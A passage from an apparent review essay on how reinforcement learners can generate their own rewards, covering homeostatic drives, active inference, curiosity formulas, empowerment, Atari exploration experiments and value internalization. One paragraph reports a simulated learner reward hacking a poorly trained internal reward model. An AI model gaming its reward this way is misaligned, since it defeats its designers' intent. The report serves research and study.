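Keramati and Gutkin's learners chose among a few actions. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave a similar reward to a simulated four-legged animal that had to control the force in eight joints 20 times a second. Its body held two nutrients, "red" and "blue", that ran down over time, and balls of red and blue food lay around a walled field. An animal that never ate would starve in about five and a half minutes. The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance between the nutrient levels and their targets, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using force. With this reward, the animal learned to walk, find food and choose the color it lacked.

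Yoshida and colleagues then copied an experiment that biologists use on locusts, in which the only food has the wrong mix of nutrients. Suppose an animal ideally eats 100 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its food contains twice as much protein as carbohydrate. Biologists have found three ways of compromising:

- *Closest distance:* the animal gets as near as it can to the ideal, with 120 units of protein and 60 of carbohydrate.
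- *Equal distance:* it eats until the surplus of one equals the shortage of the other, at about 133 and 67.
- *No interaction:* it eats the right amount of one nutrient and ignores the other, for example 100 and 50.

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function. The differences came from their metabolism. In the equal-distance animals, for example, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. Some of this success was built in, because the no-interaction animals had one nutrient that never changed and so needed no regulation. Weighting one nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as the other in the drive also moved animals from the first pattern toward the third. The model can therefore produce behavior like a locust's, but the study doesn't show that locusts learn it this way.

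A homeostatic reward can also lead to behavior that has little obvious connection with eating. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, a learner in the survival game Crafter gathered food and water, and learned to attack enemies and build shelters. The review by Yoshida and colleagues reports that the method has also worked on a physical robot. It describes a 2023 study that gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over what to do next. The competing learners did better in complex environments than a single learner, which supports Byrnes's argument for more than one reward signal.

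Trial and error is dangerous for a real body, because an animal that must overheat to learn that overheating is bad may not survive. Keramati and Gutkin simulated learners that started 30 units from their target and moved one unit per step. None of 100,000 learners got more than 61 units away in 1,500 steps, since small punishments turned them back early. But this works only when danger grows gradually, which it doesn't for someone walking toward a cliff, who gets no small punishments on the way.

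### Reflexes instead of rewards

Florentin Wörgötter and Bernd Porr wanted to remove reward altogether. In *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*, Wörgötter objects that outside rewards are not the learner's own, and adds that moving the reward inside doesn't help if the designer still decides what is good. The value of food, for example, depends on how hungry, tired or afraid the animal is, and an outsider can't observe all of that. The homeostatic formula solves part of this problem by making the value of food depend on hunger, but someone still has to choose the variables and targets.

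Wörgötter and Porr's robot starts with a reflex. When its touch sensor hits an obstacle, the robot pulls back. It also has a range finder, which responds to obstacles before the robot touches them but at first has no effect on the motors. Each sensor i has a weight wᵢ that determines how strongly it drives the motors, and the weight changes according to the rule

rate of change of wᵢ = μ × uᵢ × v′

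where μ is a small constant, uᵢ is a fading trace of the sensor's recent signal, and v′ is how fast the output to the motors is rising. Just before a collision the range finder responds. Its trace is still present when the touch sensor fires and the output jumps, so its weight grows. After several collisions, the range finder can trigger the retreat by itself. The robot then stops hitting things, the touch sensor falls silent, and the weights stop changing.

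In a test with three obstacles, a real robot never needed more than 10 forward collisions to learn this. Wörgötter says this was as fast as the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. Porr and Wörgötter also used an attraction reflex to teach a robot to collect food. The robot was only learning to make its reflex unnecessary, though it looked as if it was seeking reward.

The method works without a reward signal, but a designer still has to decide what is good and bad. Wörgötter acknowledges that this judgment is implicit in whether the reflex attracts or repels. If an engineer rewired the robot to push forward when touched, the same rule would teach it to speed up toward obstacles. The rule also only makes a response the robot already has happen earlier, whereas Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animal had to learn to walk.

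### Acting to make expectations come true

The other proposal for doing without reward is *active inference*, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. The system models how the hidden state of the world and of its own body causes its observations. The model gives each observation o a probability p(o), and the surprise is −ln p(o), which is the same measure used in the infant experiments but with a different logarithm base. The system can reduce surprise by improving its model, which is perception, or by changing what it observes, which is action.

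Surprise is hard to calculate because an observation can have many possible causes. The theory therefore uses *free energy*:

F = −ln p(o) + gap

The gap measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes are from the best beliefs it could have, given the observation. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. As *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains, the system perceives by reducing free energy and acts by reducing the free energy it expects in the future:

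expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the mismatch between the observations a plan will probably bring and those the system prefers. Ambiguity is how little those observations will reveal about the true state of the world. For example, a hungry person in an unfamiliar kitchen at night would turn on the light to reduce ambiguity and then look for food to reduce risk. *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2020) uses both risk and ambiguity to control a robot.

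The formula contains no reward, but preferences do much the same job. Keramati and Gutkin show how to translate between the two. They treat preferred bodily states as probable ones, with

p(H) proportional to e^(−D(H))

so that drive equals surprise plus a constant. If we divide the drives in the meal example by 400 to get manageable numbers, the drive is 0 at an energy of 100, 1 at 80 and 4 at 60. An energy of 80 is then 37 percent as probable as 100, and an energy of 60 about 2 percent as probable. An animal that eats to avoid improbable states does what a homeostatic learner does to earn reward.

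Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's reward, active inference gives the system a reason to reduce its uncertainty. But the system's preferences and model still need a source. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) notes that the principle doesn't specify an algorithm and that a working model needs many further parts.

### The dark room

If animals try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Nothing happens in the room, so every observation soon becomes easy to predict. Friston discussed this "dark room problem" with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark in a 2012 paper.

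They reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and animals don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms. An animal that stays in one gets hungry, and starvation is a very improbable state for a healthy member of its species. In the meal example, sitting still until energy fell from 100 to 60 would raise surprise by 4, which the animal can avoid by going out for food.

The reply works, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. An animal locked in the room without food could predict its own starvation with near certainty, so starving wouldn't surprise it in the ordinary sense. Starvation counts as surprising only because the theory compares it with the states in which the species normally lives, which natural selection has determined. A creature whose built-in expectations matched the dark room would stay there. The reply therefore defends active inference by giving preferences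 the role that primary rewards have in reinforcement learning.

A changing world also gives a learner a reason to act, even without such preferences. Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes a learner that is rewarded for avoiding surprise. In one example, building a house reduces the disturbance from changing weather, so the learner has to act to avoid surprise. This solves the problem only where the surroundings are unstable, because the same learner would have no reason to leave a room that is already quiet.

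### What is still built in

Homeostatic reward answers Ott's complaint that a game-playing program can't change how much an event is worth to it, because the same meal can be a reward or a punishment depending on the system's state. Homeostatic reward also reduces the design work for each new task, since one rule led to walking and foraging in one simulation and to shelter building in another. The designer instead has to decide which variables matter, what their targets are and how the drive combines them, and for a simulated animal also has to invent the bodily needs themselves, such as hunger.

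A physical robot has some needs that nobody has to invent, since its battery runs down and its motors overheat regardless of its reward function. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a proposal for "interoceptive AI", which would let such conditions influence how a robot learns and makes decisions. An engineer would still have to make a full battery desirable. Someone also has to choose Wörgötter's reflexes and Friston's preferences, so these methods don't give a system goals that are free of design, and evolution doesn't give animals such goals either.

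Much of what animals find rewarding also meets no bodily need. Once a homeostatic learner reaches its target, it can gain reward only by preparing for the next need, whereas Harlow's monkeys spent hours on puzzles that did nothing for their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory applies only to rewards tied to a regulated variable, and they list novelty and company among the exceptions. Company may fit after all, since a 2025 study that Yoshida and colleagues cite found circuits in the hypothalamus that seem to regulate social contact much as others regulate hunger. For exploration, they suggest adding a separate reward for novelty or prediction errors.

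## Can a machine derive reward from its own learning?

Some researchers have tried to give machines something like curiosity by building systems that compute a reward from changes in their own knowledge. In these systems, a *predictor*, usually a neural network, guesses the next sensor readings. A formula turns the quality of the guesses into a reward, which an ordinary learner learns to increase as it would a game score.

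Jürgen Schmidhuber began building such systems in 1990. His 2010 paper, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, lists the early versions. The 1990 system received a reward for prediction errors, a 1991 system for improving its predictions, and a 1995 system for information gain. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed another reward, *empowerment*, which measures how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes.

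### Intrinsic and internal

In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) sorted these formulas into a typology. Their follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, gives the example of a child who does homework to get a good job one day, a motive that is internal but not intrinsic.

Oudeyer and Kaplan call a machine's reward intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. A reward for surprising sensor readings is intrinsic, whichever sensor they come from, but a reward for a full battery isn't, because its rule has to single out the battery sensor. By this definition, homeostatic rewards like this one are self-generated but not intrinsic.

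The typology has three classes:

- *Knowledge-based* rewards compare what the system expected with what happened.
- *Competence-based* rewards compare a goal that the system has set itself with what it achieved.
- *Morphological* rewards compare sensor readings from the same moment, for example by rewarding sounds and movements that occur together.

All four rewards described above are knowledge-based in this scheme. But the class also includes a reward of C/error, where C is a constant. This reward is highest when everything is predictable, so it would discourage exploration. An intrinsic reward therefore doesn't necessarily make a system curious.

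### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest reward for curiosity is

r = C × |observed − predicted|

where the bars stand for the distance between the two. The learner goes wherever the predictor does badly. The predictor gets better there, the reward fades, and the learner moves on to something else. Schmidhuber called this fading "boredom".

The procedure breaks down when the predictor can't get better. Suppose a robot can watch static on a television, play with a new toy or play with a toy it has mastered. After some practice at each, its errors look like this:

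| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| New toy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mastered toy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will keep choosing television static over a toy, because its errors in predicting the toy shrink with practice, while its errors in predicting the static don't. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem.

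The problem can occur without real randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot doesn't know enough about the wall or its own body to predict it. A robot rewarded for prediction error could get stuck hitting the wall and damage itself.

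One possible repair is to reward errors of a moderate size:

r = C₁ × e^(−C₂ × (error − target)²)

This resembles infants' preference for events that are neither too simple nor too complex. With a target of 0.5, the robot would choose the new toy. But someone has to choose the target, and Oudeyer and Kaplan doubt that one target would suit every kind of situation. The formula can also give the same reward for a toy the robot is learning about and a picture that is permanently half random, since both can have an error of 0.5.

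### Learning progress

The last column of the table rewards the fall in error instead of the error itself:

r = earlier error − latest error

The static and the mastered toy now give the robot no reward, so it picks the new toy. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) introduced this idea to deal with random surroundings. In that system, a second module learned to estimate how reliable the predictor was in each situation, and the learner's reward was the change in that estimate.

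Schmidhuber tested a learner that derived reward from its own learning in an artificial world with 100 states. The world reacted to the learner partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The learner's error in predicting the rule-governed reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, which wasted time on states where there was nothing to learn.

Progress in one place can also guide a learner to places it has never visited. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper describes a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. After opening a few boxes, the learner needs only the simple policy of opening the next red one.

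Rewarding learning progress also limits how much reward the learner can get from one object. If the learner's error on the new toy falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the rewards add up to 0.55, for the same reason that homeostatic rewards add up to the total fall in drive. The learner gains no extra reward by forgetting how the toy works and relearning it, provided the formula also subtracts reward when error rises.

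The difficult part is deciding which errors to compare. Suppose the robot compares its average error now with its average error a minute ago, whatever it was doing. If it turns from the static to the mastered toy, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.05, and it gets a reward of 0.75 without learning anything. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer's *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, a robot with this reward would typically alternate between jumping against walls and standing completely still, because each change to standing still looks like a great improvement.

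Comparing errors only in exactly the same situation doesn't work either. A real robot almost never encounters the same sensor readings twice. A fast learner may also master one exact situation after a few tries, so it would squash a plastic toy on the floor a few times and never find out what happens on a sofa. Kaplan and Oudeyer's solution is to group similar situations into regions and compare errors within each one:

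r = average earlier error in the region − average recent error in the region

The program starts with one region that contains everything, then splits it into smaller regions as the robot gains experience and trains a separate predictor for each. The robot should first practice whatever it is learning fastest, then switch to something harder when its progress slows.

A reward for improvement can make a robot give up too soon. If its first hundred attempts at a difficult skill bring no improvement, the robot gets no more reward from practicing than from watching static, which it can never learn to predict. Byrnes raised the same problem using the example of a young songbird that learns slowly.

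Kaplan and Oudeyer also speculate about how a brain could compute learning progress. They suggest that small circuits in the cortex predict both events and their own errors, and that the slowly changing background level of dopamine signals progress. This would supply the signal from the cortex that Byrnes's account of the brain needs to explain curiosity, but Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledge that there was no definitive evidence for their proposal.

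### Information gain

A system that keeps a probability for each possibility can measure its uncertainty as *entropy*:

H = −sum of p × log₂ p

The reward for information gain is the fall in uncertainty after an observation:

r = H(before) − H(after)

For example, suppose a toy is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the robot opens one box and finds it empty, three equally likely boxes remain. The entropy falls to 1.58 bits, and the robot receives a reward of 0.42.

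This version of the formula can punish the robot for discovering that it was wrong. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the toy is in the first box and divides the other 10 percent equally among the rest. The entropy of its beliefs is 0.63 bits. If it finds the first box empty, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits and the reward is about −0.96, even though the robot has learned something important.

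Schmidhuber's 1995 system used a different measure, relative entropy, the formula from Poli and colleagues' infant study. In this example it gives 3.32 bits, because each remaining box has become ten times as likely as before. The two formulas give the same average reward over everything the robot might find, but relative entropy never gives a negative reward for an observation.

A robot rewarded for gaining information has little reason to keep watching static. Once it has concluded that every dot on the screen is equally likely to be black or white, more static hardly changes its estimates. The usual obstacle to this kind of reward is the amount of computation it takes. A picture of only 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and no program can store a separate probability for each, so practical systems have to approximate. Information gain also doesn't measure how useful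 a fact is, so memorizing a phone book could earn more reward than learning to open a door.

### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards a system for being in a position to make a difference. Its formula is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the action or series of actions, S′ is what the sensors report afterward, and I is the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. The "max" means that the formula uses whichever mix of actions makes this number largest. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of different results.

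For example, a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west. In the open, the four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two moves run into walls and leave the robot where it is. The four moves have only three different results, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore leaves the corner.

A single wall makes no difference here, because the blocked move leaves the robot in place and the other three lead elsewhere, which still gives four results. Looking two moves ahead gives larger numbers. A robot in the open can end up on any of 9 squares, for 3.17 bits, and a robot in the corner on any of 6, for 2.58 bits.

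Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used empowerment to make a simulated cart balance a pole without specifying balancing as the task. The cart can tip an upright pole either way, but it has fewer options once the pole has fallen.

A robot with this reward gains nothing from watching static, because static carries no information about what the robot has done. But the robot might get stuck at a control panel. If each of 100 buttons lights a different lamp, a robot in front of the panel has an empowerment of about 6.6 bits. It would still be rewarded for staying there after learning what every button does, because empowerment measures control, which doesn't decrease with familiarity.

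Empowerment also takes a lot of computation. If the robot can choose among four moves at each step, there are more than a million possible ten-step sequences, and the calculation requires knowing or estimating where each one leads.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues tested learning progress on a real robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO. They put it on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit with its leg. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite. It chose five numbers that controlled the direction, strength and depth of these movements.

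The robot had three yes-or-no sensors that detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had to predict their values after each action. It had no information that biting works only when it faces a toy, and random movements rarely affected the toys.

In one run on the real robot, which took most of a day, the robot went through these stages:

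1. It acted at random.
2. It mostly looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy.
4. It swung its leg in all directions.
5. It looked around one of the toys, learning when the toy appeared and disappeared.
6. It bit the toy it could bite.
7. It hit the hanging toy.

Nobody had given the robot a reward for biting or hitting anything. To find out how regular the sequence was, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. All of the simulated robots went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and 78 percent went through a period of repeatedly hitting the other. Only 34 percent went through the full sequence of looking, then biting and hitting aimlessly, then doing both with good aim.

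Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a similar experiment in which the robot could also make sounds, which a nearby "adult" robot imitated. After learning about the toys, the first robot spent its time making sounds toward the adult and listening to the replies.

The designers had still prepared a lot for the robot. They put visual tags on the toys so it could recognize them, and they made it wait after each action until everything had stopped moving. They also chose its movements. Looking depended on two numbers, biting on three and hitting on four, and the robot usually took them up in that order. So the reward led the robot from easy movements to harder ones, but the designers had determined which ones would be easy.

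### Playing without a score

A game screen is much harder to predict than three yes-or-no sensors. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a practical way to compute learning progress. They went back to rewarding prediction error but changed what the system had to predict.

Their example is a breeze moving the leaves of a tree. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, but the leaves don't matter to the player. Pathak and colleagues trained a network to look at two consecutive game images and guess which action came between them. This network has no reason to keep track of leaves, since they don't help it identify the action. A second network predicts only the features that the first one has learned to extract:

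r = (η/2) × |φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)|²

where φ(s′) is the list of features of the next image, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, and η sets the size of the reward.

In a maze based on the shooting game Doom, the player received an outside reward only for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. A learner without curiosity never found it, while one with an added curiosity reward learned to find it every time. When the distance was 350 steps, the curious learner succeeded in two of only three runs. At 270 steps, it still succeeded when white noise covered 40 percent of the image. A variant that predicted every pixel did much worse with the noise.

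Pathak and colleagues then trained a player on Super Mario Bros. with the curiosity reward alone. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although nothing rewarded it for surviving. It got stuck at a pit 38 percent of the way through. Jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and because the player had never done it, it had no sign of anything on the other side.

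The reward from curiosity can also run out. The player trained on level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on level 3 without further training. After it trained on level 3 with curiosity as its only reward, the average fell to 97.5. According to Pathak and colleagues, the player had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and no longer got any reward from the part of the level it already knew, so its skills decayed.

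*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, mazes and simulated robots. The learner received no score and no signal that a game had ended.

The curious player outscored a random one in 75 percent of the Atari games when it used features learned by Pathak and colleagues' method, and in 70 percent when it used features from a network with fixed random connections. The Mario player reached 11 levels with 2,048 copies of the game running at once. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. When curious players controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that the game program malfunctioned.

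Scoring more than a random player is a low standard, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious player scored lower. Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy television by putting a screen in a maze and giving the learner an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning to reach the goal became much slower, though some learners still managed it after long training. Pathak and colleagues' method of ignoring leaves doesn't help here, because the learner's own action changes the picture.

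### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so a learner that depends on the score gets little guidance. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) combined the score with a new kind of curiosity reward.

They point out that a prediction can be wrong because the system has little experience, because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks information or is too simple, or because training has failed to find the best predictor. Only lack of experience is a good reason to explore. Their method therefore uses a prediction problem with a definite answer. One network, f, has random connections that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to give the same output as the first, and the reward is its error:

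r = |f̂(x) − f(x)|²

where x is the current game image. The random network's output has no useful meaning. But the second network copies it well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty.

The learner estimated the future value of the score and of the curiosity reward separately. The score estimate stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise the learner might have collected an easy early reward, died on purpose and started again to collect it once more. The curiosity estimate continued into the next game, so that dying in a risky jump toward an unseen room would not mean losing all future curiosity reward.

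The table compares average final scores. "Next-image error" is a curiosity reward for failing to predict features of the following image.

| Game | Score only | Score plus next-image error | Score plus random-network error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
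| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The result on Montezuma's Revenge was a record for a method without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. The learner rewarded for errors in predicting the next image did poorly because of an accidental noisy-television problem. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so at the border between two rooms the learner couldn't predict which one it would see next. It went back and forth between them because the prediction errors kept earning it reward.

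Even without the score, a learner rewarded only for its error in predicting a random network's output found up to 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But rewarding novelty worked poorly for long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut. The learner rarely did this because the curiosity reward for it was too small.

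After collecting all the points it could reliably get, the learner often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the learner rarely experienced them.

### Did the game designers supply the reward?

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a curious player can learn to raise the score without ever seeing it, because curiosity and scoring happen to favor the same actions. Each broken brick earns points and also makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so the next image is harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which a practiced player has seen many times and can easily predict, so the curious player learns to avoid losing.

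Telling a learner when it has lost can reveal even more. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step the player stays alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. They therefore removed the signal that a game had ended, and they criticize earlier experiments for leaving it in. But dying still sent the player back to a familiar place, which works as a punishment for a learner that seeks novelty.

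Burda and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. Game designers want to keep human players interested, so they put new scenes behind obstacles and introduce difficulties gradually. A player who looks for new things will usually do what the designers intended. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to pick up keys to see more rooms.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, since nearly all of its environments were games or tasks that people had designed. The failures in Atlantis and Ice Hockey are consistent with the explanation, because a reward for novelty should fail where novelty and points are only weakly related. The walking robot is some evidence that curiosity can lead to useful skills outside a game, but the robot was free to move in any direction, so its progress along the track wasn't a good measure of what it had learned.

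If the explanation is right, the complaint about hidden design work applies to the games instead of the reward function. The curiosity reward has no term for collecting keys, but the game's designers built a world in which collecting keys leads to new things. The same reward could do much worse in a world where the most unpredictable things are useless. Animals might do better because, in Singh et al.'s account, natural selection fits their reward to the world they live in. Human infants also get help from adults, who choose many of the things within their reach.

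### Explanations and competence

Random-network rewards have remained in use. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses one to explore Montezuma's Revenge. Some work from 2025 is instead about what the existing formulas leave out.

*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, the blog post with the night sky example, also describes a miracle in which a stone produces an endless stream of blood that always follows the same path. Anyone could predict the stream perfectly within a day or two, so a reward for prediction error would disappear. The post argues that a scientist would still become more puzzled every day and might spend a lifetime looking for an explanation.

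Rewarding learning progress doesn't solve this problem if progress means only better predictions of the stream. Schmidhuber's 2010 theory offers a partial answer, because it can reward a system for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed:

r = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Both models have to describe the same history. Under this rule, finding Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward even for someone who could already predict falling apples and the motion of the planets, because the law describes both with one formula. A good explanation of the stone might likewise connect it to other facts. But the reward comes only when the system finds a shorter description, so it may not sustain a search that makes no progress for years.

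In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) use reward formulas to clarify self-determination theory, a theory in psychology which holds that people have a basic need for competence. Its texts use "competence" in four ways: having an effect, using a skill, doing a task well or becoming more capable. Lintunen and colleagues look for a formula that fits each meaning.

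For having an effect, they propose a reward from an earlier AI system:

r = |φ(s′) − φ(s)| / √N(s′)

The numerator measures how much the situation changed, using learned features that the system can influence. N(s′) is the number of times the system has reached the new situation, so the same change earns a third as much on the ninth visit as on the first. Robert White's original idea of effectance required novelty, but recent texts on self-determination theory don't. A psychologist writing the formula has to decide whether to include N. The formula also shows that the system needs some way to tell the changes it caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

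To represent the use of a skill, Lintunen and colleagues suggest a system that practices many skills and gets a reward when a separate network can tell from the current situation which skill the system is using. In simulation, this reward led to running, hopping and flipping without any instruction to move. Lintunen and colleagues report no new experiments and say that researchers still need to test the formulas on people and machines.

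## Can a learner acquire or invent its own goals?

A reward for curiosity or empowerment follows the same formula for as long as the system runs. What people find rewarding varies more. People in some places find spicy food painful, while people in others find food without spice bland. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, argue that neither inborn desires nor the physical environment can fully explain such differences, so people must learn much of what they find rewarding from each other. A learner might adopt other people's goals in this way, or set its own. Some researchers also think it could have goals without any reward.

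### When the praise stops

Suppose a girl's only reward for tidying her room is her father's praise. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm predicts that she will stop tidying soon after he leaves. Yet people keep doing many of the things their parents taught them long after their parents have stopped watching.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner reproduced the problem in a small simulation. A learner moves around a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Turning on the spot has no penalty, but each step forward has a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. Ignoring the discount, a four-step trip gives a total reward of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there and −0.18 once the caregiver has gone. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and the learner soon stopped going to the square, which was the right response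 to its new rewards.

Their solution is to give the learner a second neural network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. When the caregiver leaves, the prediction replaces the missing reward:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here U is the reward the learner tries to increase, and Rₑ is the ordinary reward from the environment (a penalty for moving). Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this network, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

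An ordinary secondary reward would have faded, because the primary reward no longer followed it. The internal model doesn't fade because it trains only on rewards from when the caregiver was present. If it also counted every later visit to the green square as unrewarded, it would soon predict 0. The learner therefore has to distinguish an absent caregiver from one who is present but gives no reward, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner build this distinction into the simulation.

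A learner could also keep its good habits by freezing its policy, so that it stops learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared this with continued training on an internal reward. They trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Learners that kept training on their internal reward did better than those with frozen policies. They did about as well as those that still received the caregiver's real rewards, although there were only ten runs of each kind. The internal model adapts more easily than the policy because it only has to recognize success, while the policy has to find a way around the new obstacles.

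The learner needs enough praise to train an accurate internal model. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner found a loop of moves that the faulty model rewarded. Its internal reward went up while its visits to the green square went down. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on a reward function without doing what its designer wanted, except that here the learner exploited a reward function it had learned. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a child is ready for independence when further feedback would improve its internal model too little to be worth the caregiver's effort.

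In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the learner could move it. After the caregiver left, the learner kept clearing the way in new grids. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a more natural caregiver would give praise as soon as the learner moved the boulder. Their learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal. A child can usually work out that the praise was for helping, which takes some understanding of what the parent wants.

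The learner ends up with a self-generated reward whose content came from someone else. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that praise is a primary reward, one the learner has from the start. Their theory therefore explains how a child could come to value tidiness, but not why the child cared about praise. The still-face experiment leaves open whether human infants find praise rewarding from the start.

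### Choosing what to practice

Children also pursue goals that nobody has praised. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) calls systems "autotelic" if they set their own goals and learn to reach them using their own learning signals. Such a system has a different reward function for each goal, rather than the single one an ordinary learner has.

For example, suppose a robot has three blocks, A, B and C. It could work like this:

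1. It represents a goal as six yes-or-no answers, one for each statement such as "A is on B" or "B is on A".
2. It picks a goal, such as a tower with A on B and B on C.
3. Its policy receives the goal along with the camera image, so one network can learn to pursue many goals.
4. After each action, the robot compares the blocks with the goal. It gives itself a reward of 1 if all six answers match and 0 otherwise.
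5. It records whether it succeeded, then picks another goal.

Many such systems also learn from their failures. If the robot tries to put A on B but puts it on C, it can store the attempt as a success at the goal "A is on C".

The robot needs a separate rule for the second step. If it picked goals to get as much reward as possible, it would keep choosing the arrangement already in front of it. A common solution is to choose by learning progress, which here means practicing the goal whose success rate is rising fastest. Sigaud and colleagues say children do something similar when they avoid goals that are much too easy or too hard.

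The designer has already limited the goals this robot can set. The six yes-or-no answers have 64 combinations, but only 13 are physically possible if each block can hold only one other. The robot can discover those 13 and choose the order in which to master them. It can't set itself the goal of hiding a block or throwing one at the wall, because the six answers can't describe those outcomes.

Language allows a much larger range of goals. Cédric Colas and colleagues trained a goal generator on the language of a social partner. It could then produce new goals, which helped the system explore. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes several more recent systems that use large language models. In Voyager, a language model proposes what to try next in the video game Minecraft and saves the code for skills that work. Other systems use a language model to invent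 tasks, then filter them with an explicit measure of how interesting they are or an automatic check of whether the system has solved them.

A sentence can describe almost any goal, but the system still has to tell whether it has reached that goal. A program can easily check "collect ten logs", but checking "build a beautiful house" requires something that judges beauty, such as another language model. The system's goals are then limited less by a list of possible goals than by what it can think of and recognize, which depends largely on its training.

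Sigaud and colleagues want people to have some influence on the goals machines choose. They point out that children learn especially well from guided play, in which an adult lets a child explore and steps in to help. The adult persuades the child to try a goal, keeps the child's attention on it and stops the child from giving up in frustration. Adults also talk children through tasks, and children later talk themselves through them, first aloud and then silently. Sigaud and colleagues see this as a sign that children internalize their tutors' guidance. On this view, a goal can come from someone else and still become the child's own, which counts against the strictest form of the ownership complaint.

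### Motives without a reward

The robot with the blocks still gets a reward each time it reaches a goal. Aaron Sloman argues that a system can form motives because of how it is built, whether or not acting on them brings any reward. He calls this *architecture-based motivation*.

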